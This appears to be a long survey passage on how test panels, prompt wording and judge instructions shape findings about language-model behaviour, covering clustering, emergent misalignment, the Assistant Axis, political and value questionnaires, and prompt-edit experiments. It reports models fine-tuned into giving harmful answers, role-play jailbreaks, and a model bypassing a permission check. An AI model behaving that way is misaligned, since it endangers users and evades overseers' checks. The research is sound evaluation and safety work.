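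The panel affects every step of clustering. Researchers often compress long lists of numbers to the combinations that vary most, so a property that hardly varies among these prompts drops out. If hedging runs from 0 to 15 and length from 20 to 900 words, length will dominate the distances unless the researcher divides each by its standard deviation, which also depends on the panel. Each group's average is taken over panel members, and researchers usually choose the number of groups, k, by how well the groups separate on the panel. The names are relative too, since a "cautious" group is cautious compared with the other groups.

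Suppose the responses to four prompts score 0, 1, 4 and 5 on hedging, and a researcher runs k-means with two groups. The result is {0, 1} and {4, 5}, which one might call "direct" and "hedging". Now add two prompts that score 14 and 15:

| Panel | Division | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four prompts | {0, 1} and {4, 5} | 1 |
| Six prompts | {0, 1} and {4, 5, 14, 15} | 101.5 |
| Six prompts | {0, 1, 4, 5} and {14, 15} | 17.5 |

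On the larger panel, k-means splits the scores into {0, 1, 4, 5} and {14, 15}. The response that scored 5 has moved from the hedging group to the direct one, although the model and the first four scores are unchanged.

The researcher could have asked for three groups, but a common method, choosing the k with the highest silhouette score, would have given two. The score compares each item's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. For the six prompts, it is 0.800 with two groups and 0.797 with three.

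One can instead keep the boundary from the original four prompts, which lies at 2.5, halfway between the two group averages. The new prompts then join the hedging group, and the original four stay in their groups. A fixed boundary is easier to test on new prompts, but it doesn't show that 2.5 marks a real division in the model's behaviour.

### Why a stable cluster can still be an artefact

The easiest test is to draw random subsets of the panel, cluster each one separately, and check whether the same prompts end up together. If they don't, the groups depend on which prompts the researcher happened to include, and the claim fails even for the population the panel was drawn from.

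Statisticians also use stability to choose the number of groups. In the popular method that von Luxburg (2010) describes in *Clustering stability*, they keep the number that gives the most stable result. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) explains that this method measures the self-consistency of the data, whereas older criteria measured how compact and isolated the groups were.

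A clustering procedure can produce the same division in sample after sample even when the data contain no groups. If thousands of hedging scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, k-means with k = 2 will split them near 5 in almost every sample, because that split minimizes the sum of squared distances between the scores and their cluster means.

A clustering can also be stable when it has too few groups. With many prompts near each of the six hedging scores, k-means with two groups would merge the lowest two pairs in nearly every sample, since they are closest together. If the pairs were evenly spaced, at 0 and 1, 7 and 8, and 14 and 15, the middle pair could join either neighbour equally well, so the result would vary from sample to sample and reveal the mistake. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* cites a result consistent with this, that resampling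 can miss the right number of groups when the algorithm minimises an objective function and the data are not symmetric.

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a stricter standard, that a clustering should be stable and none of its clusters should contain a stable split. The group {0, 1, 4, 5} fails because its split into {0, 1} and {4, 5} is stable. The evenly spread scores also fail, because each half has a stable split into two smaller halves.

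A more direct check is to run the whole procedure on artificial data with the same size and spread as the real data but no groups. If the real clusters separate no better than the artificial ones, the procedure would have produced clusters of that quality from data with no groups. Shuffling the group labels on the real data is not enough, because k-means searches for the best division it can find, and that division separates better than a random one in almost any data. For a hundred evenly spaced numbers, the lower and upper halves have a silhouette of about 0.6, while random halves have one of about zero.

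### New prompts, paraphrases and targeted changes

Resampling only reuses existing prompts, so the next test is to have other people write new ones for the same purpose, assign each to the nearest existing group, and check whether the groups still differ in the way their names imply. If they don't, the groups probably reflected the original prompt writer's phrasing or choice of topics.

This test should not require the groups to keep the same share of the prompts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by altering 5% of its training data. Although the training had certainly instilled the traits, their rates often differed between the two collections of prompts used to test for them.

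Paraphrasing a prompt should leave it in its group, unless the group is supposed to be about wording. If the prompt moves, that suggests the clusters track surface features of the text. A targeted change to the feature that supposedly defines a group should move the prompt out of it. For example, if a group supposedly contains hedged answers to uncertain questions, supplying the missing facts should move a question out of the group. If the question stays, that suggests the group is about something else, perhaps its topic. Neither test means much alone, because an algorithm that put every prompt in one group would pass the paraphrase test, and one that assigned prompts at random would seem to respond to targeted changes.

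A cluster that passes all of these tests may still do no more than summarise the scores used to form it. For the cluster to be useful, membership should predict behaviour not used to form it, such as whether the model will give way when a user objects. If the researcher also proposes an internal cause, such as a direction in the activations, changing that direction should change the behaviour. If it doesn't, the proposed explanation fails, though the cluster itself may still be valid.

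### Clusters of mathematical reasoning

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues applied several of these tests in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (September 2026). To find out whether models group mathematical problems internally by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by solution method, such as checking every case, they gave 3,800 problems from five sources to eight open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

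Each model first wrote out a solution. The researchers then ran the problem and solution through the model again and recorded three numbers for each of its modules. Two measure the size of the activations over the reasoning text, and the third multiplies that size by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to the module's weights. The researchers compressed the resulting list to 20 numbers and applied k-means separately to each of the 40 combinations of model and source, using silhouette scores to choose a number of groups from 5 to 12. This gave 225 clusters. They claim that the clusters are real, correspond to approaches, and follow a change of approach more than a change of wording.

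To test whether the clusters are real, they compared each clustering with 200 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. The actual clustering had the higher silhouette every time, in all 40 combinations. But k-means clusters would also have higher silhouettes than shuffled labels on data with no structure. The silhouettes were modest, between 0.12 and 0.32. The totals also imply that at least 21 of the 40 clusterings had exactly five groups, the smallest number allowed, so the number of groups may reflect that limit more than the models.

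There is better evidence that the activation clusters are not simply the benchmark's topics. When Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the solutions by their words, 82% of the clusters drew more than 70% of their members from a single topic. When they clustered by activations, only 37% did, and over half of those came from a source in which every problem has the same topic label. In the two collections of competition problems, only 1 of the 86 activation clusters drew that heavily on one topic.

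To test whether the clusters represented approaches, the researchers showed two language models the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. The models found a specific approach shared by at least four of the five in 82% and 77% of clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of sets of five random solutions from other clusters. This control is too easy to beat, because five near neighbours may resemble one another even if there are no clusters. The BERT study found clear patterns at the ends of random directions for much the same reason. A fairer control would be the five nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen solution.

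The last experiment used 50 of the problems. The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each problem, along with a total of 130 prompts that asked for a particular approach, and clustered the new solutions. The shift rate is the share of problems whose approach prompts landed in at least two clusters. Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases that stayed in the same cluster as the original wording.

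| Model | Shift rate | Paraphrase invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Seven of the eight models met the standards the researchers had set in advance, which were a shift rate of at least 0.50 and an invariance of at least 0.70. Mistral-7B missed the invariance standard because just over half of its paraphrases changed cluster. Its shift rate, the highest of the eight, is therefore weak evidence about its approach.

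The two columns can't be compared directly, because a problem counts as shifted if even one of its approach prompts falls in a different cluster from the others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a paraphrase stayed in the same cluster 72% of the time. If three prompts each did so independently, all three would stay only 37% of the time (0.72³), so up to 63% of problems could count as shifted without any change of approach. The measured rate was 64%. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives at most 45%, but the measured rate was 94%, which is far more convincing evidence of an effect of approach.

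The clusters in this experiment were also newly made from the 280 rewritten prompts, so it doesn't show that the 225 clusters the judges named respond to approach. A request for a different approach may also change the length or layout of a solution, and the clusters could reflect those changes instead. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the parts of the model that might implement an approach, and they describe the clusters as recurring signatures rather than a unique taxonomy, which is much more modest than their title. The results support the narrower claim that, in most of these models, the requested approach affects the activations in a way that topic labels don't capture.

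### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions after they fine-tuned it only on insecure code. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, and others argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Their measure, which most later studies copied, amounts to a very simple clustering. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

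The panel of questions behind the term is small. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the question files from the original work. The main file has 24 questions, some of which require the answer in a data format or a code template. Another has 48 preregistered questions on subjects such as medical advice and vulnerable users, and two shorter files test for deception. Many later studies used only eight open-ended questions.

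Other researchers have since tried new questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, and compared the original 24 questions with a harmfulness benchmark and with everyday questions that three other language models had written. These are the average scores after fine-tuning, where 100 is best:

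| Questions | Harmlessness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 original questions | 48 | 38 |
| 200 everyday questions | 68 | 34 |
| 320 harmfulness questions | 22 | 18 |

The effect clearly extends beyond the original questions, but its size depends heavily on the panel. Scores on the everyday questions also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The alignment judge could mark down answers that were merely useless, which the harmlessness judge ignored. Zhang and colleagues call the misalignment "broad (yet uneven)". Some of the unevenness was predictable, since the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

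In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether "misaligned" names one thing. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items in total. They left out items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. The harmful answers in the training data therefore seem to have caused the changes in the other models, rather than fine-tuning itself or the test questions.

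The rate on the eight original questions predicted the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at predicting the kind of change. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate), four times what sampling noise would produce. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18, so a researcher with only the original panel would have reported no misalignment in them.

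The average change also differed greatly between models: it was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's change may be lost ability, since it also dropped nearly seven percentage points on capability tests. For Qwen, Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may not reach enough of the model's unusual architecture. They trained each combination only once, so nobody knows how much the profiles would vary between training runs.

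A related effect appears without fine-tuning when the prompt contains harmful examples. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this unusually carefully, using 64 questions and ten separate sets of eight examples in each of two domains, finance and sports. When the harmful text appeared as earlier answers by an assistant, 32% of the scored answers were misaligned for finance and 34% for sports. When the same text appeared as documents, about 1% were. The confidence intervals account for variation in both the questions and the examples, as Clark asked psychologists to do, and the interval for the difference of about 30 percentage points is still well above zero.

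Framing also matters in fine-tuned models. If the training prompts tell the model to be malicious while it learns to write insecure code, the resulting model does much better on the standard questions. But researchers in 2025 found that the harmful answers return when a system prompt recalls the training, such as by telling the model that it writes insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found especially high rates of misalignment when the system prompt encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. Their prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Clean results on the standard panel are therefore panel-relative, as bad results are.

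The most ambitious explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training on insecure code is evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who would write it, such as a malicious one. They cite an experiment on GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature, which is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Misaligned behaviour increased when researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The experiment on examples in the prompt fits this account, because a harmful answer by the assistant is evidence about the assistant's character, while a harmful document is not.

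Other results fit the persona account less neatly. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. On eight of the original questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, about the same as one published rate for insecure code (4.0%). Defenders of the persona account could say that odd preferences also suggest an odd character, but to explain the effects of both malicious and harmless training data, they would need an independent way to tell which characters will produce misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

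The tendency Betley and colleagues found has therefore held up. Narrow fine-tuning on harmful answers often makes a model give more harmful answers elsewhere. But the later experiments count against the idea of a single trait that appears everywhere to a similar degree, which is what "the model has become misaligned" suggests.

### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that is supposed to measure how closely the model is keeping to its usual helpful persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived it using 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, that they developed with another language model. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions, and the researchers averaged each model's activations to get a vector for each role.

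They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most, and so on. In all three models, the leading direction had fantastical characters such as bards and leviathans at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary answers, with no role, lay almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles. It was close to the leading direction, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

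No one has to choose a number of groups here, but the role list has the same influence as the six hedging prompts, because the leading direction is the one along which these particular roles differ most. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the 240 questions but used 75 social roles at five levels, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The leading direction now ran from individuals to large institutions. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the original study, its cosine with an axis defined by social scale was 0.98. The ordinary answers, previously at an extreme, were now nearest the middle level.

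Qin and colleagues chose their roles to differ in social scale, so it is unsurprising that scale came first. Lu and colleagues' list, which includes both leviathans and consultants, is not neutral either. They describe it as probably incomplete, and they checked it against 240 character traits, which gave a similar leading direction. That check helps, but the same team chose the traits and used the same procedure. A stronger test would draw roles at random from a source outside the project, such as a register of occupations or the characters in a library of novels.

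The new list undermines the claim that the Assistant Axis is the main axis of a model's "persona space", but it doesn't show that the axis is unreal. A model can easily have both an Assistant Axis and a scale direction. In the two 8-billion-parameter models where Qin and colleagues compared them, the cosine between them was only 0.23 and 0.35, and removing the Assistant Axis left the order of the social roles almost unchanged.

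Their study also shows why a stable result needs a comparison with structureless data. The order of the roles held up on questions and instructions that they had left out when building the axis. But the axis built from the true level labels did not order the roles significantly better than axes rebuilt from shuffled labels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, subtracting one group's average from another's can produce a direction that separates almost any two groups of a few dozen points. The match between their axis and the leading direction did pass its permutation tests.

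The best evidence for the Assistant Axis comes from interventions. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant end, all three models became more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They also tried 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. Before any intervention, these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end made harmful answers significantly rarer.

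They then tried a gentler intervention, which changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold on the axis. In Qwen and Llama this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the threshold and layers using results from these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new jailbreaks.

Position on the axis also predicts behaviour, but only moderately. The model's position after a first exchange in some role had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers to the next question. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis seems to measure how far the model has moved from its usual character and to give little information about which character has replaced it.

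*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a second method, examining individual features from a sparse autoencoder that make a speaker more like the Assistant. Nearly all of them affected the Assistant and the roles it plays, but not characters in a story the model was writing. The Assistant doesn't speak in those stories, so its traits would not be expected to appear there. Still, the result suggests another limit. If the Assistant Axis behaves like these features, it would describe the model in conversation but not in everything it writes.

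### Results of each test

The table gives the outcome of each test for the three findings. "Open" means that none of these experiments settles the question.

| Test | Mathematics clusters | Emergent misalignment | Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the panel | Open | Passed, for examples in the prompt | Open |
| Structureless data | Open; beat only shuffled labels | Passed, with control models trained on good answers | Open |
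| Fresh prompts by other authors | Open | Passed, but the amount varies widely | Failed as the leading direction; otherwise open |
| Paraphrases | Passed in seven of eight models | Open | Open |
| Targeted changes | Passed, though weakly in some models | Passed, for framing | Passed, for assigned roles |
| Predicting other behaviour | Open | Passed for the amount of harm, not the kind | Passed, moderately |
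| Changing the internal cause | Open | Passed in GPT-4o | Passed in three models |

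## Behaviour under reworded tests and in real conversations

A researcher can ask a model whether it leans left or values some lives above others, but the answer may depend on the wording of the question, the replies it permits and the setting it describes, much as a probe's direction depends on its wrapper. Some researchers have measured this dependence by deliberately rewording tests. Others start from conversations that people have had with a model, which are more realistic but make causes harder to work out.

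### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. By early 2024, at least twelve papers had used the test on language models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that ten of the twelve had used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers.

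They then gave the test to ten models of the time without forcing an answer. Four of the models never picked an option, and even the most compliant picked one for only 76% of the propositions. In 95 of the 100 other replies they read, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Adding an instruction to choose worked well on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on GPT-4. The Llama 2 models obeyed a plain instruction to choose but stopped obeying it when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

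Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings of the opening question on the two most compliant models. Asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved it from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), where negative numbers mean left on the first axis and libertarian on the second. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 23 of the 62 propositions, depending on the wording.

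The researchers also asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in the free text. No answers changed in the opposite direction. Most of the changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones. But the one-way pattern suggests that the models may just tend to agree in multiple-choice tests and disagree in essays. In that case, the political direction of the shift depends on which way the test happens to phrase each proposition.

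Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test by citing a 2024 study in which David Rozado found that models' political biases had the same direction on various questionnaires. This is compatible with the instability, because a model's position can vary a lot without changing the direction of its bias. The questionnaires may share a multiple-choice format, so agreement among them doesn't show that the direction would hold in essays.

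Röttger and colleagues recommend making local rather than global claims about a model's opinions, testing models in the way people will use them, and checking every result for robustness. A local claim in their sense is a panel-relative finding. They suggest that more thorough training might make later models more stable, so their figures describe the models of early 2024, not language models in general.

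### Coherent preferences and unstable answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the much more ambitious claim that large language models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, requiring the reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the replies, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

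They modelled the choices by giving each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. These utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

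A low rate of cycles could still be specific to questions answered with "A" or "B". The best evidence against this is a test that asked for free-text answers to questions such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict answers outside the format used to derive them, though they don't account for a large minority of those answers.

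The most widely discussed result was Mazeika and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this from the model's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a far more sceptical view of models' values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shift in a model's answers was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This threshold is low in one respect, because national averages differ much less than individual people do.

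In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The effect of changing the format depended heavily on the value. When the models were asked for reasons before the rating, their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their preferences about power distance, roughly the acceptance of hierarchy, shifted by only 0.015. Switching between four, five and six points on the rating scale changed preferences by less than 0.1 for every value.

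Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question's format, and warn against treating them as evidence of biases inherent in the model.

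However, the neutral answers do not fully explain the ranking. A model with no preference should favour neither country once the researcher averages over both orders. A manager who calls all applicants equal but picks the taller one whenever forced to choose has a bias in how she breaks ties. Mazeika and colleagues expected something similar, noting that GPT-4o may deny the preference when asked directly. But their phrase "exchange rate" suggests that the model would make these trades even when it isn't forced to choose, and the neutral answers are evidence against that.

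The two papers mostly measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, while Khan and colleagues ask whether its answers stay the same when the format changes. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes x, y, z in one format and z, y, x in another. Its preferences are coherent within each format, because neither ranking contains a cycle, but the ranking is panel-relative. A direct test would estimate utilities separately in several formats, at least one with a neutral option, and see how closely they agree.

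Both papers used models from early 2025 or earlier, and Khan and colleagues grant that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances. The present evidence supports saying that a large model's forced choices are orderly, but a claim about which lives it values more must specify how the question was asked.

### Noise, and the wording of the judge's instructions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Before attributing a change to the wording, a researcher needs to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its replies to a prompt, and a researcher collects four replies to each of 26 rewordings that in fact make no difference. By chance, all four replies will be flattering for about three of the rewordings (26 × 0.6⁴), and each of these will seem to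 raise flattery from 60% to 100%. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the randomness to zero, but then each wording gives only one answer.

The instructions to the judge matter too, when a language model does the grading. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this separately from the wording given to the model under study. They were interested in errors in the step-by-step explanations that models give for moral judgments about pictured scenes. GPT-5.2 explained its judgments on 50 scenes under each of three prompts, and a judge model looked for errors. The judge found errors in 23% of explanations with the original prompt, 26% with a paraphrase, and 19% with a prompt that told GPT-5.2 to stick to what it could see. (Oddly, neither 23% nor 19% of 50 is a whole number.)

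To test the judge, they used explanations into which they had inserted known errors, and changed only its instructions:

| Judge's instructions | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| The same task, with definitions of the three errors | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Definitions, and a reminder to check for missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

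Detection of omissions varied by 59 points, whereas GPT-5.2's error rate had varied by 4 points between the original and strict prompts and by 7 points across all three prompts. A researcher who reworded only the questions would have missed the larger effect.

False alarms matter even more for the error rate. Park and colleagues graded GPT-5.2 using the instructions with definitions, which led the judge to find errors in 20% of sound explanations. If that rate also applies to GPT-5.2's explanations, a model that made no errors would score about 20%, close to the 19 to 26% they measured. They decline to treat their error rates as intrinsic to the models and rely instead on how the error types rank by frequency, with omissions the most common.

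### Showing that wording makes no difference

The 4-point difference is too uncertain to show how much GPT-5.2's error rate depends on the prompt. With 50 explanations for each prompt, the difference has a standard error of about 8 points if the samples are independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 12 points under the strict prompt to a fall of about 20, so the strict prompt might have no effect or might prevent nearly all of the errors.

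A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no effect, but data from a small or noisy study are also compatible with large effects. Because collecting less data makes a non-significant result more likely, such a result is not by itself evidence that an effect is small.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tries to show that the true difference lies within it, usually with two one-sided tests. For a margin of two percentage points, one test must reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −2 or lower, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is +2 or higher. With each test at the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −2 and +2. A researcher with too little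 data will therefore fail to show equivalence rather than conclude that there is no effect.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used this method with the American law school admission test, which consists of multiple-choice questions on logic and reading. Eight models answered 1,037 questions under three prompts. One prompt just asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set procedure, and the third allowed only a single-letter reply. The table shows accuracy for six of the models. The nine comparisons for each model presumably cover the three pairs of prompts on the whole test and on each of its two sections.

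| Model | Plain question | Expert instructor | Letter only | Comparisons equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

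None of the six models differed significantly in overall accuracy between the prompts, but the equivalence test results varied by model. QwQ-32B's three averages lie within 0.1 points of one another, yet the data were sufficient to establish equivalence in only four comparisons.

The uncertainty in the difference between two prompts' averages depends on how many questions change from right to wrong or back. With 1,037 questions and identical averages, the confidence interval fits inside the two-point margin only if fewer than about 15% of the questions change. GPT-5 gets so few questions wrong that at most 2.6% could change between the first two prompts. A model that is right 57% of the time under either prompt could change on nearly half of the questions and keep the same average. The near-perfect scores therefore made equivalence much easier to show for the strongest models. They also make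 two points a rather generous margin, because a fall from 98.8% to 96.8% would nearly triple the number of errors.

Small samples can also mislead by showing an effect that larger samples do not. On a separate test of 77 questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B rose from 53% with the plain question to 70% with the letter-only prompt, a significant difference. The larger set of questions showed no such effect.

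These results don't conflict with the political ones. Questions on the admission test have correct answers that stay the same whatever the prompt, unlike the question of whether the rich pay too much tax. All eight of Ku's models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and the letter-only prompt shortened only the reply. When Ku turned this reasoning off in the two models that allow it, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, a larger change than any of the prompts had caused in those models. Ku found equivalence for only three prompts and one sort of question, so the check is still needed when measuring values.

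### Real prompts with one thing changed

All of these tests use prompts that a researcher wrote. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real users' requests. Its procedure, CHIVE, came out of a research programme at Anthropic. Most of the prompts are from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers rerun them on other models, mostly ones with published weights such as Gemma and Qwen, so the responses are not the ones the users received.

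The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

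In one case, a user asked for an explanation of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit rather than on the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. In their evaluations, an edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They exclude edits that fall in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with no effect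 will almost never produce a change of 50. However, the evaluation covers only very large and very small effects, and many influences on a model's behaviour are probably moderate.

The results also don't show how common any behaviour is, because the investigator looks for oddities instead of sampling at random. They are better evidence that a model can do something, and of what makes it do so on a particular prompt.

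### Why reading the activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools for interpreting activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features active in it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one of the tools.

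None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models studied, for predictors from three companies, and after attempts to find better ways of using the tools. As in tests of wording, failing to find a benefit does not show that there is none, but after this many repetitions a large benefit seems unlikely.

The predictor used the tools' outputs. In the randomNum case, one output described the model as probably generating an integer between min and max, which suggested the right answer. Other outputs missed the cause or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. It needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated such a link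 in only 0.6% of cases.

The same kinds of tools had succeeded on models with an implanted quirk. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning, which a tool can flag because nothing in the prompt explains them. When a phrase in the prompt causes the behaviour, the tool has no unexplained traces to flag.

The predictor was allowed only to read the activations, because one that could edit them or the prompt would come close to running the experiment itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the activations lack the causal link or the tools fail to reveal it.

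Developers already use such tools in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model saw its bypassing of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it seen doing so as wrong, which is a prediction about its behaviour under other conditions. They advise treating such causal claims as suggestive when the evidence comes from activation-reading tools. They add that the behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in their evaluation, and the tools may do better on them.

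### What carried over to new settings

The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They then tested the models in settings the training had not covered.

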